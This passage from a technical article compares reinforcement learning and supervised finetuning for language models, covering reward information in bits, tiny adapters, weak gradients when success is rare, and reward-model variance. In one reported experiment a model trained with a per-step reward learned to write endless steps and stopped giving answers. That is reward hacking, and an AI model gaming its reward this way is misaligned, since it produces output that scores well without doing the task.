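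The saving is real but probably smaller than the headline figure. The 91 hours leave out about 50 GPU-hours of preparatory training for the critic, which several runs shared. A developer doing only one run would need about 141. Each terminal setting also had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gap. GRPO took 342 hours to reach that score with larger batches, since every run had the same number of updates. Wei and colleagues did not try giving GRPO small batches and more updates, which might have taken fewer GPU-hours.

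The terminal critic also had access to the hidden grading tests and the target state of the computer. This adds no bias, because the information does not depend on the policy's next token. An ordinary critic worked about as well on maths, but the study has no equivalent comparison for terminal tasks. Developers who train with verifiable rewards usually have such information, but it is not available for tasks with no answer key, such as writing a letter of condolence.

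The saving disappears at large batches. With 2,048 episodes per update, GRPO matched PPO on terminal tasks with 18% to 29% less computation. Developers who can easily generate many episodes therefore have little use for a critic, but there is good reason to train one when each attempt takes an hour. Wei and colleagues used a single starting model for each kind of task and did not vary the critic's size, so the batch size at which a critic stops being worthwhile could be quite different for a frontier model.

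These 2026 experiments with language models all used automatic checks or game results as the reward. The comparison by Ahmadian and colleagues used reward models trained on human preferences, and it favored dropping the critic. The results are compatible because the answers in that comparison were short, and a critic helps least in short episodes. It is still unclear whether a critic would help RLHF on long conversations or agent tasks when a learned reward model scores the result.

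## How much information a reward carries

A critic can spread a reward across the tokens of an answer, but the critic learned its predictions from rewards too. Several researchers have used information theory to argue that rewards are too meagre a source for efficient learning. The argument has four steps:

1. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information per episode.
2. A demonstration carries information on every token.
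3. An episode can take thousands of tokens to generate, and generating text is expensive.
4. Reinforcement learning therefore learns less per unit of computation than supervised finetuning.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes the entropy of an unknown quantity as the average number of bits needed to identify it. Identifying one of eight equally likely values takes 3 bits, because three yes/no questions can cut the possibilities from eight to four, then two, then one.

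### Bits and the pass rate

Suppose the policy gives the correct answer with probability $p$. Seeing the correct answer then carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is large when the policy thought the answer unlikely. A pass/fail result carries, on average, at most the binary entropy of $p$:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a pass/fail result |
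|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, a failure carries only 0.0014 bits because it was almost certain to happen. A success carries 10 bits, but it comes once in a thousand attempts. An attempt therefore carries 0.011 bits on average, and seeing the answer gives nearly 900 times as much information.

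The pass/fail result has the higher figure in the last row because its 0.47 bits is an average that includes failures, which happen one time in ten and carry 3.3 bits each. The 0.15 bits is the surprise when the policy's favorite answer turns out to be right, and a pass carries the same amount. If the policy's probabilities are accurate, seeing the correct answer gives at least as much information on average as checking one guess, since anyone who knows the answer can do the check.

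Proponents of the argument sometimes plot the pass rate on a logarithmic scale. Scaling laws for pretraining suggest that each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, so going from 0.00001 to 0.1 should take four times as much as going from 0.1 to nearly 1. A pass/fail reward carries very little information over most of that range. At a pass rate of 0.00001, it carries about 0.0002 bits per episode, compared with 17 bits for the answer.

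This is a good reason not to train a language model from scratch with pass/fail rewards. It matters less for a pretrained model, whose pass rate depends on the prompts, because the developer can choose prompts that the model solves about half the time. On hard tasks there may be few such prompts. (Low pass rates also make the gradient very noisy, which is a separate problem from the number of bits.)

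### Guessing one of N values

Suppose a policy must produce one particular number from 1 to 1,024, and every number is equally likely at the start. A demonstration reveals the number, which is 10 bits of information. With only right/wrong feedback, the policy needs about 512 tries on average if it never repeats a number, and 1,024 if it guesses at random each time. In general, finding one of $N$ values with right/wrong feedback takes on the order of $N$ tries.

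Right/wrong feedback is slow because the first guess is almost certainly wrong, so the result carries about 0.011 bits, far below the limit of one bit per try. Feedback of "higher" or "lower" has the same one-bit limit, but it finds the number in about ten tries because each reply can halve the range.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, tests this task on small neural networks. With 10, 100 and 500 possible values, learning from right/wrong rewards took 19, 129 and 599 episodes, while supervised learning always took 2. A third version gave higher rewards for closer guesses. It took 7,004 episodes with 10 values, and with 100 or 500 values it had not succeeded after 10,000 episodes, even though a graded reward can carry more bits than a right/wrong one. The post attributes this to the network getting stuck on guesses that earned partial credit.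 The same test on language models succeeded in only 3 of 120 runs, probably because of poor training settings, so these results apply only to small networks.

### The figures for language models

In *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), John Schulman used the argument to explain the performance of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in reinforcement learning. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter. Even with the smallest standard adapter, it worked as well as training every weight.

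Schulman attributes this to how little information the adapter has to store. One experiment used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 3 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained without prior SFT, was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Those 5.3 million episodes supplied at most one bit each, so Schulman predicted that a small adapter could reproduce the model's results. When episodes run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning would absorb roughly a thousandth as much information per token as supervised learning.

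The limit of about one bit follows from the form of the policy gradient. The update from one episode is

$$G=\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\hat A$ is the answer's advantage. The gradient term has billions of entries, but anyone with a copy of the policy could compute it from the answer alone, without knowing how the answer would score. Only the advantage depends on the unknown reward function $R$. Given everything that happened earlier in training, the information the update carries about $R$ is therefore limited by the entropy of the advantage:

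$$I(G;R)\le H(\hat A)$$

If the advantage can take only two values, each episode provides at most one bit of information, however large the model. If the policy never succeeds, the advantage never varies and the limit is zero. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An agent that runs commands also sees their output, and training it to predict that output could provide much more information from the same episode.

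*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares the information that models get from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. A token of training text can carry at most about 16 bits, which is enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Ord estimates that the figure falls to about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the model can already predict much of the text. Reasoning models in 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per episode, so a pass/fail reward gave them less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long agent tasks, Ord guessed a million tokens per episode, which gives less than 0.000001 bits per token. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

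Ord checks the figure of 3 bits against the size of GPT-4. If the model has a trillion parameters, which take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and trained on 10¹³ tokens, it has room for 3 bits per token. But parameters hold much less information than the space they take up would allow. Thinking Machines Lab cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, which would give GPT-4 room for only 0.2 bits per token. The gap would then be about fifteen times smaller, but still very large for long episodes.

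Long episodes are slow to generate because a model has to produce an answer one token at a time, whereas it can process all the tokens of a finished demonstration in parallel. The argument is weaker where it uses the maximum information a method could deliver to infer how much a model learns.

### Ceilings and noise

All these figures are upper limits, as Ord acknowledges. A model may not absorb all the information available to it, so it does not necessarily learn more from a method with a higher limit.

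The actual limit can be much lower than 320,000 bits. Suppose the 32 answers to one maths problem end in seven different numbers, of which at most one is correct. The 32 rewards then have only eight possible patterns, because either one of the seven numbers is right or none is. Together they carry at most 3 bits instead of 32, so 10,000 such problems would supply at most 30,000 bits.

Graded rewards raise the limit. A checklist with four independent items has 16 possible results and can carry up to 4 bits. Ord points out that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

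The human judgements behind a reward model can also carry several bits each. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine carries up to 18.5 bits, and a ranking of four carries up to 4.6. The maximum for all 33,207 training prompts is therefore between 150,000 and 610,000 bits, depending on how many answers were ranked for each. The real figure is lower because raters are inconsistent. If a rater picks the better of two answers 73% of the time, each choice carries only 0.16 bits about which answer is better.

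In RLHF, how much the policy can learn about people depends little on the number of episodes. By the data-processing inequality, which Lu and colleagues include among their basic tools, processing data cannot add information about its source. InstructGPT's reward model scored 256,000 answers in each training run, but those scores could only give the policy information about the contractors' preferences that the reward model had already learned from their rankings.

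### How much of a demonstration is wording

In a post, Thinking Machines Lab puts the typical loss on language model datasets at about 1 bit per token, so a 500-token demonstration contains about 500 bits. That is the information needed to memorise the text, and Thinking Machines Lab says it overstates what a model needs for learning that generalises.

For a correct answer $y$, the total splits exactly into two parts:

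$$-\log_2\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-\log_2 p\;-\;\log_2\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\ \text{correct})$$

The first part, $-\log_2 p$, is the surprise that the answer is correct, where $p$ is the policy's pass rate. The second is the surprise that it is this particular correct answer. If the pass rate is 0.001, only 10 of the 500 bits concern correctness, and the other 490 concern the choice among correct answers, such as whether to work out 17 × 20 or 17 × 4 first. A demonstration ten times as long would still carry only 10 bits about correctness, so the claim that supervised learning gains useful information in proportion to the number of tokens is too simple.

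Some of the 490 bits can still be useful. A demonstration might use a method that the policy rarely tries and that also works on harder problems. A pass/fail reward on an easy problem would not distinguish that method from any other that reaches the right answer.

Without a demonstration, the policy has to find a correct answer by trial and error. At a pass rate of 0.001, this takes 1,000 attempts on average. At 0.0114 bits each, those attempts supply 11 bits in total, about as much as a demonstration supplies about correctness. Much of a demonstration's advantage is that someone else has already done the search. SFT on the policy's own successes still requires this search, because the policy must first generate them.

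### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning often improves a language model substantially within a few hundred steps, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is a thousand or a million times less efficient than next-token prediction. The best reply to that claim is that a few bits are enough when the model is already strong and the bits are about success at the task. A reward supplies very little information, but nearly all of it is about that success, while most of the enormous amount that next-token prediction supplies is about text in general.

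Lu and colleagues similarly argue that any reinforcement learning agent with limited memory has to choose which bits to learn. Its aim is to earn more reward, whereas the aim in communication is to transmit as many bits as possible. Learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment takes as many bits as learning something important.

The number of bits needed depends on what the model can already do. Suppose a pretrained model has 1,000 habits for approaching maths problems and one of them, checking each step before continuing, nearly always works. Picking out that habit takes 10 bits, even if the answers are 10,000 tokens long or the model will use the habit on a million problems. Learning 10,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,000 equally likely values, takes 100,000 bits. With only right/wrong feedback, the model would need about 500 guesses per fact, or 5 million in total, while one demonstration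 of each fact contains all the information needed.

Reinforcement learning with sparse rewards cannot teach a language from nothing, because it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. When the model lacks the necessary behaviour, developers have to supply it first through pretraining or demonstrations. This helps explain why game-playing agents trained from random parameters needed so many episodes, since they had to learn everything from the reward.

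*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a simplified model. During pretraining, a share $p$ of the examples includes worked reasoning. When $p$ is below one third, pretraining alone struggles, but the number of rounds of reinforcement learning needed for perfect accuracy grows only in proportion to

$$\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

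This is 4.6 when 1% of the examples include reasoning and 9.2 when 0.01% do, so making the reasoning a hundred times rarer only doubles the number of rounds. The number of episodes can grow much faster, because when successes are rarer, each round needs more episodes to collect the same number of them.

Ord suggests that the missing bits affect how broadly a model learns. Reinforcement learning could produce deep skill in the areas developers choose to train, while next-token prediction teaches the model about thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose. This fits the idea that a few relevant bits are enough for a narrow improvement. Ord presents the effect on breadth as a hypothesis, and the bit counts alone do not establish it, because one general habit can improve many skills at once.

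### Whether bit counts explain scaling

If low information were the main obstacle, it should also explain how performance improves as developers use more computation for reinforcement learning. In another essay from October 2025, *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising a maths benchmark score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning, or only 100 times as much computation per answer if the model thinks for longer instead. Ord also estimated that an improvement as large as a new GPT generation, which took a hundredfold increase in pretraining, would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. These estimates are rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from one of the main charts, and the second estimate combines several uncertain conversions.

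The essay linked this poor scaling to the low information in rewards, but a reader pointed out a mistake in this reasoning. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining at every level of performance, its curve on a graph with a logarithmic computation axis would shift to the right but keep the same slope. Ord's estimates describe a shallower slope, which requires reinforcement learning to become less efficient as training goes on.

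Ord agreed that the theory did not quite fit the shape of the data, and suggested that lengthening episodes might explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of episodes completed so far, total computation grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in computation then buys only ten times as many episodes, which would halve the slope. Ord's figures for reinforcement learning and pretraining imply a slope only a third as steep, so something else must explain the rest.

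### Small adapters

If a reward carries little information, the resulting change to the model should fit into few parameters. LoRA makes this easy to test because its rank, $r$, sets the adapter's size. For a weight matrix $W$, it trains two thin matrices and adds a multiple of their product to $W$:

$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so the adapter trains only 8,192 numbers.

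Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of maths problems, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a larger and harder set. With the learning rate tuned for each setting, low-rank adapters (LoRA) were about as accurate as full finetuning, and rank 1 was enough for Llama. In supervised finetuning, the adapters matched full finetuning at first and then fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a similar result for RLHF, in which PPO with LoRA matched or slightly beat full finetuning on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

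The contrast between the two kinds of training is weaker support for the low-information account than it appears, because performance was measured by correct answers in the reinforcement learning runs and by loss on target text in the supervised runs. That loss depends on every choice of wording, so an adapter too small to imitate the wording of a large dataset might still learn the underlying task.

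### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the adapter much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix by

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions of the original matrix, and the $P_i$ are small random matrices that never change. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which all the matrices in the model can share. A single number can therefore change every layer, but only in a direction fixed in advance.

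The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 mathematical word problems, with GRPO and with SFT:

| Trained parameters | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

They report that SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match GRPO. GRPO with few trained parameters also worked on harder problems. The model's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196. Full finetuning reached 55.2%.

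Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each method separates signal from noise. Across many sampled answers, features that lead to success correlate with higher rewards, so their effects add up, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. A demonstration has no reward attached, so SFT treats every token as equally worth learning, and the model has to store incidental details along with useful ones. They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only needed a change of style, such as writing longer answers.

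TinyLoRA shows that a very small update can be enough, but it does not measure how much information reinforcement learning delivers. The update had 13 parameters of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Training used four answers per problem and three passes through the data, or about 90,000 episodes. The rewards could therefore have carried up to 90,000 bits, of which the update could hold less than 0.3%. The same 13 parameters would have worked just as well if each episode had carried a thousand bits.

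The SFT result supports the view that relevance matters more than quantity. The 13 values that give 91% accuracy were also available to SFT, but SFT did not find them because it was optimising the probability of the written solutions. Those solutions also came from outside the model, and Morris and colleagues note that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of on-policy training.

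The size of the gain on GSM8K is also uncertain. In the comparison with SFT, the model scores 76% before training, but in the paper's benchmark table the same model scores 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Different prompts or answer formats might explain the discrepancy. Measured against the higher baseline, reinforcement learning added less than four points, and the small SFT updates made the model worse. The gains on harder benchmarks are larger, but the paper has no SFT results for those.

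Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case training a few parameters might mostly help it use what it had memorised. All the tests were on mathematics. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) extends the comparison to Mistral and DeepSeek models, and searches for TinyLoRA's few coefficients with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try.

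A small update does have one clear theoretical benefit. If an update takes $b$ bits to write down and the model trains on $n$ independent problems, then with probability $1-\delta$ its success rate on new problems of the same kind falls short of its training success rate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10 percentage points. For full finetuning, with over 100 billion bits, it gives a number far above 100%, which guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain more refined guarantees of this type. The simple formula assumes that the pretrained model had not already seen the training problems.

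### Testing the capacity explanation

If rank-1 adapters succeed because pass/fail rewards carry so little information, richer rewards should need larger adapters. Gernitis tested this prediction on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project at Stanford. The project used GRPO with three rewards: one for a correct final answer, one for each reasoning step, and one for each token based on how likely a larger model was to write it. For each reward, it trained adapters at five ranks from 1 to 256 and also ran full finetuning, with three random seeds per setting.

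Rank 1 matched full finetuning for every reward. With the final-answer reward, accuracy rose from 37.5% before training to 55.0% at rank 1 and 55.3% with full finetuning. With the per-token reward, it rose to 42.7% and 42.0%. With the per-step reward, it peaked at 46.7% and 48.3%, before the model learned to write endless steps and stopped giving answers. The per-token reward gives the most feedback but produced the smallest gain, although 100 training steps may have been too few for it.

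Gernitis concludes that the experiment falsifies the capacity explanation, but the training runs were probably too short to show this. Each run had 1,600 episodes of at most 1,536 tokens, so even the richest reward, at one bit per token, would have supplied at most 2.5 million bits. By the project's rough estimates, a rank-1 adapter for this model could store between 0.3 million and 3.4 million bits, so it might never have filled up. Accuracy was measured on 100 test problems, which leaves a margin of error of about 5 points. The experiment does show that a rank-1 adapter can succeed with a dense reward, so its success with a pass/fail reward is weak evidence that the pass/fail reward carried little information.

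*What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning changed a model's weights about one-seventh as much as SFT did but improved the model more. No individual weight changed by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights. A small change in the right direction can improve a model's answers more than a large change that mostly affects their style, so the size of the change doesn't measure how much the model learned.

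A better test would use a task that requires the pretrained model to learn many bits of new information, such as thousands of invented facts. Researchers could train progressively smaller adapters with SFT and with reinforcement learning, and measure the share of facts the model gets right. If the low-information account is correct, then to learn the same number of facts, reinforcement learning should need far more episodes than SFT needs demonstrations, but an adapter of about the same size.

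## Why updates are weak when success is rare

The number of bits in a reward limits how much a policy can learn from it. Separately, when success is rare, the average policy gradient is tiny, and most groups of attempts produce no gradient at all.

### A toy calculation

Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, and a single adjustable number $z$ sets the probability $p$ that the policy gives it:

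$$p=\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SFT on the correct answer maximises $\log p$. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else maximises the expected reward, which is $p$ itself. The two slopes are

$$\frac{d\log p}{dz}=1-p,\qquad \frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

At $p=0.001$, SFT moves $z$ at a rate of 0.999, while reinforcement learning moves it at an average rate of 0.000999, which is a thousand times slower. At $p=0.5$, the rates are 0.5 for SFT and 0.25 for reinforcement learning.

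If $z$ changes continuously at these rates, the time SFT takes is the change in $z+e^z$, and the time reinforcement learning takes is the change in $e^z+2z-e^{-z}$. Going from $p=0.001$ to $p=0.5$ takes 7.9 units of time with SFT and 1,013 with reinforcement learning, or 128 times as long:

| Change in pass rate | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 2.3 | 905 |
| 1% to 10% | 2.5 | 95 |
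| 10% to 50% | 3.1 | 13 |
| 50% to 99% | 103 | 108 |

Reinforcement learning takes almost nine tenths of the 1,013 units to raise the success rate from 0.1% to 1%. Above 50%, the two methods take about the same time.

This toy calculation assumes that SFT is given the correct answer and that reinforcement learning is given the exact average gradient, which would take a huge number of attempts to measure. It also treats the prompt in isolation. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on an easier problem can raise $p$ on this one.

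### Finetuning on the policy's own successes

The factor of $p$ doesn't depend on the sigmoid or on there being only one correct answer. For any policy and any 0/1 reward, the expected reward is the total probability of the correct answers, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,p=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\ \text{correct}\big]$$

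The average on the right is the SFT gradient on correct answers that the policy wrote itself. The policy gradient points in the same direction but is $p$ times as long. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, SFT on that one success makes a full-sized update, while the plain policy gradient averages the same update with 999 zeros.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proves an equivalent result, that the gradient of $\log p$ is the average gradient over successful attempts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) likewise describes most reinforcement learning for language models as supervised learning on text the model generated.

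The identity therefore doesn't show that training on rewards gives a worse update direction than SFT on the same successes. It also doesn't apply to demonstrations from other sources, which can move the policy in a different direction.

The two methods match only at the first update. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) points out that SFT, unlike a policy gradient, can keep training on the same successes without correction, and that its target is then the old policy restricted to successful answers.

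### Groups with no successes

If the gradient were only small, a developer could raise the learning rate. The harder problem is that the developer has to estimate the gradient from samples, and at low pass rates most samples contain no success:

| Pass rate | Chance that 16 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 50% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 |
| 1% | 85% | 69 |
| 5% | 44% | 14 |
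| 10% | 19% | 7 |
| 50% | 0.002% | 1 |

When every answer in a group fails, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so those attempts use computation without changing the policy. The same happens when every answer succeeds. At a pass rate of 99.9%, all 16 attempts succeed 98% of the time.

A method with a fixed baseline updates on failures by making each failed answer slightly less likely. When there are thousands of possible wrong answers, this barely raises the probability of the right one.

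A large batch usually provides some training signal even when success is rare. With 500 prompts at a pass rate of 0.1% and 16 attempts at each, the policy produces about eight successes in 8,000 attempts. Training can make progress on those eight, but each one still takes 1,000 attempts on average.

### What rescaling can restore

Many training methods enlarge small updates. GRPO, for example, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Tajwar and colleagues compare methods by the weight they put on $\nabla p$ for each prompt. The weight is 1 for the ordinary policy gradient, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $1/p$ for maximum likelihood, which is the SFT objective of maximising $\log p$. At $p=0.001$ these weights are 1, 32 and 1,000. In the toy calculation, the ordinary policy gradient takes 1,013 units of time to reach 50%, which is 128 times as long as SFT. With GRPO's weight it takes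 63 units, about eight times as long as SFT.

Those weights hold only for very large groups. In a group of 16 with one success, the success has an advantage of 0.94 before dividing by the standard deviation and 3.87 after. The division therefore enlarges the update about fourfold instead of 32-fold. It has no effect when every attempt in a group fails, which happens in 98% of groups.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also compensates for small gradients. It divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so multiplying every gradient by 0.001 hardly changes the steps. But Adam rescales the whole batch together, so it doesn't correct for differences between prompts. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and half have 0.1%, the toy rates are 0.25 and 0.001, and the hard prompts still contribute 250 times less than the easy ones.

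The method that Tajwar and colleagues propose, MaxRL, corrects this imbalance by dividing the sum of the successful gradients by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. They derive it from the expansion

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. With $N$ attempts per prompt, MaxRL optimises the first $N$ terms, so more attempts bring it closer to maximum likelihood.

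One test of MaxRL used ImageNet, an image classification task where a model can be trained on either the correct label or a reward for guessing it. Ordinary policy gradients made almost no progress from the low initial pass rate, even with very many guesses per image. MaxRL with enough guesses closely followed supervised training. On maths problems, with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and 16 attempts per problem, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. These results are good evidence that some of the weakness at low pass rates comes from the objective, and that a one-line change can reduce it.

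MaxRL still makes no update when every attempt fails. In the MaxRL maze experiments, the policy first needed a short period of supervised training so that it would sometimes succeed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, find the same limit in theory. They show that for a simplified language model that starts with probability $\alpha$ of writing the correct answer, adapting the step size to the gradient removes a factor of the answer's length from the upper bound on training time but leaves the factor of $1/\alpha$.

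Rescaling can also amplify the checker's mistakes. Suppose 0.1% of answers are correct and the checker wrongly accepts 0.1% of the incorrect ones. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong, and a method that gives rare successes more weight enlarges the updates from both the correct and the incorrect answers.

### Credit within a long answer

Long answers make success rare because many steps have to go right. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, the policy gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The pass rate is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. If a separate number like $z$ controls each step, with $q=0.9$ for the chance of getting it right, the average rates of improvement are:

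| Training signal | Rate for each step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a correct solution | $1-q$ | 0.1 |
| A separate reward for each step | $q(1-q)$ | 0.09 |
| One reward for the final result | $q^{50}(1-q)$ | 0.0005 |

A final reward gives a signal about 175 times weaker than step-level rewards, although the policy is already good at every step.

As in the 17 × 24 example, using a single advantage for the whole answer also penalises the correct steps of a failed solution, here about 45 out of 50. Averaging over many answers corrects this, but longer answers need more episodes because gradient noise can grow with length.

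*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) proves a related result for a small transformer that has to apply a list of operations in order. The transformer can already carry out each operation and only needs to learn how to combine them. When the reward depends only on the final state, policy gradients can learn short lists. Beyond a critical length, the gradient for a nearly random policy becomes exponentially small, but SFT can still learn because the demonstration shows every intermediate state.

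### Reward models that give similar scores

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer a score instead of a pass or fail, so there are no groups in which every answer fails. Updates can still vanish if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy usually writes, because every advantage is then close to zero.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across answers sampled from the policy:

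$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\ \text{from}\ \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

For a pass/fail reward, the variance is $p(1-p)$, the rate from the toy calculation. Their main theorem is that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the reward model's score and the true reward it is meant to predict. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and the constant depends on the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the network.

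A reward model's accuracy depends only on whether it ranks answers correctly, not on how far apart its scores are. Suppose a policy writes three letters of condolence equally often, and their true scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model ranks them perfectly but scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, which puts the best two in the wrong order. If the policy has a separate adjustable number for each letter, its average true score initially rises 45 times as fast with the second reward model. With enough training, the second model leads the policy to settle on the second-best letter, while the first slowly leads it to the best one.

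Multiplying the first reward model's scores by 50 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance if its scores differ widely only between answers that the policy almost never writes, so the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model using several reward models, with a strong existing reward model standing in for human judgement as the true reward. Some of the reward models learned from comparisons of the policy's own answers and others from answers in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. One had the true reward's exact ranking but deliberately compressed scores:

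| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model could work better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Gao and colleagues had already measured this over-optimisation.

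After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the one designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. The experiment used the leave-one-out method, which does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, which would enlarge small differences between scores but also the reward model's errors about them.

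In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance gave every policy the largest gain in the score used for training. It did not give the largest gain in true reward because its accuracy was low. A developer choosing a reward model should therefore check its variance and accuracy on answers from the policy that will train against it.

### What the starting model has to cover

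The forum post *An on-policy, sample-efficient NLP post-training approach not requiring verification* gives a popular version of the argument, describing GRPO as needing many rollouts to get a noisy signal. According to the post, this signal may be enough to concentrate what the starting model can already do but is unlikely to teach it much more. Theorists have used the concept of coverage to make this dependence on the starting model precise.

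Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between the probabilities that the best KL-penalised policy and the reference model give to any answer:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\max_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the best policy writes a certain proof half the time and the reference model writes it once in 100,000 attempts, the coefficient is at least 50,000. Finding the proof by chance would take roughly that many samples from the reference model.

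They prove that in the worst case no algorithm in their framework can avoid this search. With rewards scaled to a maximum of 1 and enough adjustable parameters, an algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible answers or sample a number of answers of at least the order of

$$\min\big\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{1/(2\beta)}\big\}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The proof hides one good answer among many. An algorithm can search through possible parameter settings, which takes exponentially many samples as their number grows, or keep drawing from the reference model until the answer appears.

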